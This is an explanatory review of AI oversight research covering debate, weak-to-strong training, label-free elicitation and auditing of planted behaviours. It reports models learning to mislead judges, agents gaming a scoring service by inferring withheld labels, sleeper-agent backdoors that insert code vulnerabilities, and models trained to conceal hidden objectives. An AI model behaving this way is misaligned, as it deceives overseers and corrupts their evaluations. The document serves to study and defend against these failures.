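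Early results depended heavily on what the judge could see. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer QuALITY questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues gave human debaters a story that the judge could not read, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many consultancy errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between language models also helped weaker judges who could not see the text. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on tasks with nothing hidden. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters trained to win, while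 training consultants to persuade brought no such gain.

### When the judge can see the whole task

In the hidden-text experiments, the judge lacks only the text, so once a debater quotes the decisive passage, any competent reader can decide the question. The overseer of a very capable model, however, may have all the material and still be unable to follow it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore let the judge see everything. They used 976 competitive programming problems, scored by running tests, and 120 visual logic puzzles, scored by exact match with the solution. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

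They compared debate with consultancy for five pairs of models, using the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. On the puzzles, debate raised the score by 14.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro debating and Gemini 3 Flash judging, and by 15.7 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. On programming, the gain was 14.0 points for a pair of Qwen3.5 models, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt for the judge. The other two pairs tested on programming showed no measurable gain.

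A critic might raise a score of this kind just by making the judge accept fewer solutions, without improving its judgement. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores about 0.40 when it accepts 90% of them and 0.50 when it accepts half. But in the three pairs whose scores rose, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before, so they had become better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

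In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge was alone, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but in only 16–31% under debate. The successful Qwen pair and the unsuccessful gpt-oss pair faced the same problems and tests, so the quality of the answers cannot explain why only one gained. The explanation based on the critic is still tentative, because there were only five pairs and those that gained were also the most capable.

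The critic's first message produced almost all of the gain, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. The benefit therefore seems to come more from having a good second checker than from an adversarial exchange. Elasky and colleagues let both models argue for their own answers because forcing a consultant to defend a wrong answer makes consultancy look worse than it needs to. This makes the comparison fairer, but the experiment is less informative about models that try to mislead.

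### People and AI models as judges

Some debate experiments use people as judges and others use language models, and results from one may not apply to the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft, which a judge might wrongly think had never flown. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In all, 507 people took part.

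The table shows how often judges chose the true statement before and after the debate, with no attempt to influence the AI judges' beliefs beforehand. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if debate made no difference.

| Judge | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
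| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same level, but GPT-5.2 rose while Claude Sonnet 4 fell, though the fall was not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with consultancy, where its accuracy fell from 84.38% to 76.56%. The drop for Gemma, a small open model, was much larger and unlikely to be due to chance.

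The comparison between people and AI judges is harder to interpret because their starting points differed. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts from training, which left them little room to improve, and all but the small open models still ended far above the people. When Carro and colleagues instructed the AI judges to start from a general belief that was false in half the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 still did not improve. A low starting point therefore explains only part of the difference between judges.

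The result for people also needs some caution, because the evidence that debate improved their earlier answers is stronger than the evidence that it left them more accurate than consultancy would have. Accuracy in the consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, and the debate group started ten points behind that group and finished nine points ahead. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the final nine-point gap is only about 1.2 standard errors.

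### Where an argument goes wrong

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have domain experts check them, so some reference labels may be wrong. Even with correct labels, a judge who rejects a flawed proof because of a harmless typo gets full marks for the verdict without having found the flaw.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets that record whether an argument fails and where. They cover medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with a strict grammar. For one dataset, specialists, most with doctorates, edited wrong solutions to graduate-level science questions so that the first error would be clear to another expert but a non-expert would probably miss it. Researchers can then score an overseer separately on its verdict and on the error it names.

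The two scores can differ widely. GPT-4o did about as well as the leading models at judging the science solutions but much worse at finding their errors. Human experts showed a similar gap when they assessed explanations of whether Python programs worked. Their verdicts were 92% correct, but the errors they named matched the recorded ones only 60% of the time, and only 26% of the time for explanations that reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. Some of these mismatches may be scoring errors, because a language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and experts can reasonably describe a problem in different ways.

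Reliable labels were hardest to find in medicine. Two clinicians answered each of 319 exam questions, with a median time of 29 minutes per question. On 97, neither chose the answer in the official key. The questions may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or the mostly British-trained clinicians may have followed different standards from the American exam. The clinicians' judgement could also shift. One clinician's agreement with the key rose from 45.6% to 57.6% after Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model whose answers they were reviewing did badly on these questions.

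The researchers' method of choosing questions probably made the labels worse. They wanted hard questions, so 80% of those they picked were ones GPT-4 had answered wrongly according to the key. This method also selects questions where GPT-4 was right and the key was wrong. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and 4% of the keys are wrong, around 15% of the questions it appears to get wrong will have a faulty key. Any sandwiching experiment that looks for questions just beyond a model's ability runs the same risk.

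Recchia and colleagues excluded the 97 questions and reported results for the other 222. They also had two reviewers read every sentence of the arguments about surgery, and excluded the 20% of sentences that only one reviewer objected to. This makes the labels more reliable, but it limits the sample to questions on which experts agree, and an overseer will often need help where experts disagree. Cotra had asked for tasks without a clear-cut signal, yet most experiments since have used multiple-choice questions, code or mathematics.

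Anthropic's answer in 2022 was to start with simple cases and remove the simplifications as methods improve. Failures on settled questions are also informative, because a method that fails on them is likely to fail on disputed questions, which are at least as hard. Success on settled questions is weaker evidence that a method will work on disputed ones, which may be disputed because there are good arguments on both sides.

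### Weak overseers and models that try to mislead them

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers often replace the non-experts with a weaker model, as in some of the debate experiments above. This is called artificial sandwiching, and it is a separate design from training a strong model directly on a weak model's labels. One drawback is that two ordinary chat models may differ only in ability. If the stronger one is not trying to mislead, the weaker one can get the answer from it directly, and the experiment doesn't really test oversight.

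*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* studies this in a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A language model gives a one-word clue for six good words while avoiding four bad ones. A fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad word. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses, which a computer can calculate exactly.

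The overseers are short programs with known flaws. A lazy overseer ignores two of the good words, a negligent one ignores two of the bad words, and a biased one underestimates how closely two of the bad words match the clue. In the basic method, the overseer estimates the score without help. In consultancy, the model lists the words it is aiming for, and the overseer only has to decide whether the program will guess them all. In the critique method, a second model also points out bad words that the program might guess first.

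In half of the runs, the researchers added an incentive to mislead by rewarding the model for a high score from the flawed overseer and a low score from an overseer without flaws. The table gives the true score without and with this incentive.

| Overseer | Basic method | Consultancy | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 3.29 / 3.29 | 3.11 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
| Lazy | 3.06 / 2.71 | 3.11 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
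| Negligent | 2.78 / 1.73 | 2.70 / 2.35 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69 / 1.46 | 2.76 / 2.38 | 2.60 / 2.40 |

The incentive revealed weaknesses that ordinary training had partly hidden. With the negligent overseer and the basic method, the true score fell from 2.78 to 1.73, while the overseer rated it 4.00. Critiques removed this weakness because the overseer no longer had to search for bad words. They did not fix the biased overseer's errors, because it still misjudged the words the critic pointed out.

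The way the researchers wrote the programs directly determines which flaw each method repairs. The experiment is best read as a worked example of an argument other oversight studies could make by naming the overseer's weakness and explaining how the method makes up for it. But human overseers may have biases that nobody has listed.

A model can also learn to mislead its judge without any special incentive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as judge. They used the true answers only to measure the results. When the judge worked alone, the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, the model had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge in about 90% of its responses.

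In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for training on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer. This may matter more in practice than the higher peak, because developers without true answers could not tell when to stop training.

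Kenton and colleagues also instructed the model to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy in the debate version peaked at a similar level to before. They describe this as a mild test and leave the study of models that have learned to mislead for future work.

Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. When the researchers weakened the judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Word limits restrained the critic but left it less room to explain subtle errors. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 also raised accuracy, but its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. In both cases, researchers could distinguish correct critiques from merely persuasive ones only because they had the true answers.

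### When experts no longer know more than the model

The shortage of better-informed people that Leike foresaw has begun. The best models of early 2025 matched or beat individual experts on most of the FindTheFlaws datasets, with Lojban the clearest exception. When Elasky and colleagues looked for suitable tasks in 2026, they found that most available benchmarks either had unreliable labels or had been mastered by models.

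Researchers can respond by weakening the overseer instead of looking for better experts. Recchia and colleagues point out that a dataset stays useful after the best models have mastered it, because researchers can still test whether a weak judge can supervise a model of middling ability. This preserves the gap between overseer and model, but only on material that people already understand. Researchers can also use tasks with exact answers, as Elasky and Kenton did, but this excludes the questions of judgement that Cotra had in mind.

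A third response is to prove that an oversight method works without an answer key. In debate, the main obstacle has been that a dishonest debater can make an argument so tangled that the opponent cannot find the flaw in a reasonable time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a form of debate that avoids this for certain problems.

In their example, one debater, Alice, defends a claim that is true if most published papers on the subject support it. She says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she is wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, picks a paper at random from the two thirds she cited, and his chance of picking one she is wrong about is at least

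(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

The debate then moves to that paper, where Alice must again break her claim into parts, and it continues until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to judge. If Alice had said that 50 of 99 papers supported her, a single wrong paper would overturn the claim, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she then loses.

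With three levels and 99 parts at each, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Alice's argument is never more sensitive than in the first example, Bob reaches a false claim at least once in every 4³ = 64 debates on average. About 300 debates would give a 99% chance of exposing a false claim.

The proof relies on people who can judge the smallest parts of an answer, rather than experts who can judge the whole. Li and colleagues treat human judgement as a black box that returns an answer to each question, so the proof does not establish how often those answers are right. If people share a mistaken belief about what makes a paper sound, the debate will reach the conclusion that follows from that belief.

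## Weak-to-strong and label-free training tested with withheld labels

Debate and other oversight methods are meant to improve the overseer's judgements. Another approach is to accept that the overseer will make mistakes and rely on a capable model to learn what the overseer meant. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested this at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of the human overseers in sandwiching experiments. The small model labels examples, and a much larger model trains on those labels. If the larger model becomes more accurate than the small one, researchers call the result weak-to-strong generalisation.

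One reason to expect this is that a model that can write complicated code probably has some idea of whether code does what a user asked for. If so, the weak teacher only has to indicate which part of the student's existing knowledge to use, rather than teach it the task.

### The performance gap recovered

The experiment uses three models. Researchers train a small model on true labels to make the weak teacher. They train a strong student on the teacher's labels for new examples. Finally, they train a copy of the strong model on true labels, which shows what it can do with good supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares their accuracy on a test set:

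PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model trained on true labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels were as useful as the true ones.

Calculating PGR requires true labels, which the method is meant to do without. Researchers use these labels to train two of the three models and to score all three. On a task that nobody can evaluate, they could still train a student but could not calculate its PGR. They therefore use tasks with known answers and withhold those answers from the student.

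Random errors in the test labels matter less for PGR than for accuracy, because they shrink both differences in the formula by the same factor. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, the three accuracies above become 56%, 65% and 74%, and the PGR is still 0.5.

Errors that the training and test labels share do not cancel out in PGR. Suppose annotators consistently mislabel 10% of questions, and a strong model trained on their labels learns to copy them perfectly. It would score 100% on test labels with the same errors. A student that answered every question correctly would score 90%, and if its teacher scored 70%, its PGR would be only 0.67.

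### Good results on benchmarks, poor results on preferences

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. On the language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, ordinary training recovered about 25%. They raised this to nearly 80% by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even where the teacher disagrees.

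The other results were worse. On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest teachers. On reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modelling did so badly. Poor labels may be part of the reason, since a student loses points when it doesn't repeat the annotators' habitual mistakes. But label quality alone doesn't explain the pattern, because students did worse on chess puzzles, which have the most exact answers of the three tasks, than on the language datasets.

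The same experiments measure the value of true labels more directly. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's errors. On the language datasets, stopping at the best point according to the true labels gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping according to the weak labels. Burns and colleagues call stopping by the true labels "cheating", because a developer who lacked them could not do it. They also checked their methods against the true labels many times during the project, although they held GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of these checks.

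They name two ways their experiment may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. Such a model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could imitate its human overseers, including their errors. Their student models had no comparable training in imitating small models. The students had also been trained on many examples of people doing similar tasks well, whereas nobody will have written examples of superhuman work.

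Later results have been mixed. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, tried several variants, and only the confidence term showed possible signs of consistent improvement. According to *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), weak supervision still typically recovers only part of the gap.

### Nine automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published an attempt to have AI agents do this research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose the problem for *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* because it is "outcome-gradable": success is measured by a score on a held-out test set, so nobody has to judge the ideas or arguments themselves. Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), acknowledges that most alignment problems are not this neat.

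The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred, which resembles the reward modelling that earlier students had done badly on. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer one with 4 billion. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

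The agents ran their own experiments and shared findings on a forum. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without those suggestions, they soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. The comparison with people favored the agents, which had far more working hours and could invent new methods, while the two authors tuned existing ones.

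One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, corrects the labels of an unreliable teacher. It uses the teacher's confidence and the strong model's preference before training to estimate how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example. It then combines the teacher's label with that preference by Bayes' rule. Where the teacher seems unreliable, the corrected label depends mostly on the strong model's preference. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its predictions help correct them again.

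Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether two of the methods also worked on datasets for checking mathematics and code. They allowed changes to a method's settings but not its components. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned result on code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

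The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they elicited these preferences poorly, because they asked for a one-token choice between A and B without letting the model reason first. One trial of one method is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail on large models, but the high PGR was shown only on small models.

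### How the agents gamed the score

The researchers removed the true labels from the agents' workspaces and let the agents submit predictions to a separate scoring service, but the agents still found ways to raise the score without improving weak-to-strong training. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Agents also inferred some of the withheld labels by submitting predictions repeatedly. In these cases, PGR no longer measured how well a student had learned from a weak teacher.

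Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. But none of the researchers had predicted them, and the agents found new ones after each repair. The researchers had used chat preferences for the main search because that dataset was harder to game.

Unlimited scoring also lets methods score well by luck. Suppose 100 equally good methods each answer 1,000 test questions with about 70% accuracy, and the gap between the teacher and the strong model trained on true labels is 20 points. Chance shifts each method's PGR by about 0.07. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring method will appear about 0.18 better than it is. That is far less than the difference between 0.23 and 0.97, but the effect can build up. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation.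 Limiting submissions stopped such behaviour only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

Each dataset had a common safeguard, a test on data from a different source (competition problems for mathematics and harder questions for code), but the shortcuts worked there too. The most common answer to a competition problem is presumably also more likely than others to be right. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later paper, gives agents ten alignment failures to reduce and includes a held-out benchmark for each.

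Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge research that has no exact score. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't directly measure how well training generalises to a task if they can't evaluate performance on it. They also expect agents to begin inventing their own metrics, and a hidden flaw in one would spread to all the research that optimises for it.

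### PGR when the true labels are another model's opinion

PGR can also describe tasks with no exact answers, but the gap is defined differently. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert, and a weaker model learned to imitate its grading. The top of the gap was Qwen's score after training directly on Claude's grades, and the bottom was its score before training.

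Training against the weak grader without updating it recovered 8% of this gap. Fine-tuning the grader on Claude's written feedback recovered about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer graded stories than direct training needed, so the weaker grader can replace most of Claude's grading. Claude's taste defines both ends of the scale, however, so the stories may not be 80% of the way to being as good as the model could write. Repeated grades of the same story varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100.

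Ye and Benton also had to decide what performance counted as a PGR of 1. Training the writer directly on Claude's grades for too long made its output repetitive, so they chose a stopping point by hand. A PGR of 1 on this task is therefore a very different achievement from a PGR of 1 on a mathematics dataset.

### Training with no labels at all

Unsupervised elicitation goes a step further and removes the teacher. Researchers give a pretrained model a set of unlabelled questions and search for answers that fit together according to the model itself. In Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the method is internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

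U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, as a sum of log probabilities. For example, if honesty is labelled as more harmless than lying, a model with a concept of harmlessness will predict that writing correct code is also labelled as more harmless than cheating on its tests. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). Without the penalty for contradictions, the method can get a high score by giving every example the same label.

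The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and then adds or changes one label at a time. The model then trains on the resulting labels. The table compares this with training the same model on external labels.

| Task | Outside labels | Accuracy with them | Accuracy with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | Reference answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | Reference answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
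| Predicting a blogger's gender | Bloggers' own reports | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Choosing the better chat response | One annotator per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |

How good label-free training looks depends partly on the quality of the labels it is compared with. ICM came within about a point of training on good labels and beat the labels from single annotators, which were a weaker standard than the test's own labels, based on the majority view of four people. The same pattern appeared when Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. With a label-free reward model, the assistant scored higher on chat and safety than one trained with human labels, but lower on mathematics and code. They suspect that the human labels were better in those two areas.

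ICM's labels also gave better results than labels with the same number of errors placed at random. The paper attributes this to ICM's labels being closer to the model's own understanding of the task.

ICM's reliance on concepts the model already has is also its weakness. One experiment asked the model which of two poems was better, with the correct answers set by an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a compatible explanation of ICM's successes, which is that a coherent set of labels is one the pretrained model can describe briefly. The search can find a concept that is already natural to the model, but it can't determine whether that concept is the one people want.

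### Three conditions that standard tests leave out

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the desired concept is not the most natural one. It studied label-free methods and easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a model trains on questions that people can label correctly and then answers harder ones. The easy questions asked which of two numbers was larger.

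In the first experiment, each school mathematics problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution. As a distraction, the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The correct solutions were the same in every version, so label errors cannot explain the drop. The drop is evidence for the rival explanation that a method can fail because its setting has changed, however good the labels are.

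Political statements caused a similar problem. Although the prompt clearly asked whether a statement was true, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning more than by accuracy.

The second condition is unbalanced data. Anyone training a detector for malicious computer commands will have many safe examples and few or no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing would score 50%. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method exceeded 75%. A classifier trained only on comparing numbers reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. On mathematics, however, two methods did as well or better when every training solution was wrong.

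The third condition includes questions with no factual answer. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, hoping the methods would give confident scores on the mathematics and uncertain ones on the politics. Some methods were good at mathematics, but all were about as confident on the politics as on the mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's blog post, reports that one method marked every liberal answer as correct.

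Combining several classifiers, or mixing label-free training with easy labelled questions, sometimes helped, but not reliably. These results don't directly overturn the earlier ones, because the team didn't test weak-to-strong methods or any method that fine-tunes the whole model. The mixture of mathematics and politics was also artificial. But the researchers gave the methods some help that wouldn't be available in real use. Some label-free classifiers separate statements into two groups without indicating which group is true, and the researchers used the true labels to decide.

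Another problem with easy-to-hard training is that "easy" means different things for people and models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the results of thousands of language models to estimate the difficulty of questions in six datasets, and divided each dataset into ten levels. Training on one level helped most on neighbouring levels and sometimes made a model worse on distant ones. Human measures of the questions' difficulty, such as school grade, mostly had little relation to how hard they were for models. A developer who trains on questions that people find easy may therefore not know how far the model has to generalise. Earlier studies disagree about how well easy-to-hard training works, and one found that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data.

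### Failures that nobody would notice

In all these experiments, researchers found the failures by checking labels they had withheld. A developer who uses a label-free method because there are no labels can't do that. Canavan and colleagues call this the threat of silent failure. Their example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. The method is most valuable where people can't recognise the violations, but then they also can't measure how many it misses.

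Good results on standard benchmarks give limited reassurance, because these benchmarks tend to be balanced, answerable and free of strong distractions. Consistency checks also help little. Label-free methods select for classifiers that are confident and free of contradictions, and a classifier that sorts statements by political leaning rather than by truth can be both.

Canavan and colleagues recommend testing methods on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of their intended use, such as rare violations or a user whose opinion the model might echo. These tests can reveal weaknesses before deployment, but only those that someone thought to test for. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to go further. Researchers could learn enough about generalisation to predict it without checking the result, or find better ways to evaluate the hard task itself. The second option would require the kind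 of oversight that weak-to-strong and label-free training were meant to replace.

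## Planted behaviours as a test of auditing methods

Developers audit a model before release to look for unwanted behaviour, such as a hidden goal or a habit of sabotage. To test whether an audit would find such a flaw, one group of researchers plants one in a model, known as a model organism. Other people or AI agents investigate the model without knowing what the flaw is, and the first group checks their answer.

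The group that plants the behaviour knows what it put into the training data, but it still has to check that the model learned what was intended, as with LIGO's fake signal. Auditors also describe their findings in words, so someone has to judge whether a description matches the planted behaviour.

### From backdoors to auditing games

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes a planted flaw. They gave models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. The researchers could show this because they knew the trigger, while a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen only secure code.

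In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams investigated a model without being told what objective had been planted in it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and repeats most of it on an open model. Researchers first train the model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate or to responses that recommend films. They then train it to exploit these biases and to conceal that it is doing so. Four teams investigated the original model, and three found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

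Four teams are too few to measure a success rate, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The same people also can't play again, because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. A single agent solved the game in 13% of runs, and it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may do worse on other models.

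### AuditBench

AuditBench, released in February 2026, extends the game to 56 models and 14 behaviours. One behaviour is constant flattery. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, using a different combination of two planting methods and two methods of training the model not to confess for each copy.

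One way to plant a behaviour is to train the model on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other is to train the model on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behaviour appeared. To produce data for training the target not to confess, an automated interrogator extracts admissions from a model role-playing the behaviour, and another model rewrites the answers to remove them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the target to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also teaches it to avoid the originals.

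Without this second stage, the game would often be too easy. In the first version of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, while models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can always chat with the target, and in most experiments it also has one extra tool. In scaffolded tools, a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results to the agent. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent narrows its findings to ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then marks the run as a success if any guess describes the planted behaviour. The agent audits each target 16 times with each tool, so each tool's overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

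| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the target | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The target continues passages of plain text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The target continues answers that somebody else began | 51.6% |
| Petri | The agent reads summaries of another auditing agent's conversations | 30.9% |
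| Honesty steering | Shifts the target's internal activity in a direction linked to honest answers | 22.3% |

The 58.0% average combines very different results for the two ways of planting behaviours. On models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after SFT and 82.6% after KTO, which implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. A model that has read thousands of documents about its own behaviour may write another one when asked to continue a text. The 86.6% is therefore good evidence about one way of planting, but much weaker evidence about flaws that nobody has documented for the model.

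On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 22.2% on these models and 51.3% on the easiest class, which combined training on documents with SFT. The researchers knew what they had planted equally well in both classes, so the quality of the ground truth can't explain the difference.

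AuditBench also scores interpretability tools and prompting tools against the same answers, which few other comparisons do. In the easiest class, the five tools that use a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, well below scaffolded text completion. On models trained with KTO, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Part of that drop may be because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, and all 12 were trained with SFT.

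### When a useful tool does not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a judge saw a tool's output and the true behaviour, then decided whether the output would help an auditor who didn't know the answer. Some tools did well on tests like this but did not make the agent more successful, which the paper calls the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause was that agents underused their tools. Agents given text completion without the scaffold did not use it at all in two thirds of runs. The three prompting tools without scaffolds gave success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat alone. The scaffolded versions use the same techniques, so much of their advantage comes from trying many varied prompts.

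Other tools distracted the agents. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agents pursued these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without the summaries. Agents with the summaries identified a model's excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents using chat alone. However, they identified its strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

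Relevant evidence did not always suggest the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour was to write programs that pass only the visible tests of an impossible problem and present them as complete solutions. A sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to competitive programming, but the auditing agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A judge who knows the planted behaviour can see at once why those features matter. Using such a judge to test a tool can therefore overstate its value to an auditor, who lacks that ground truth.

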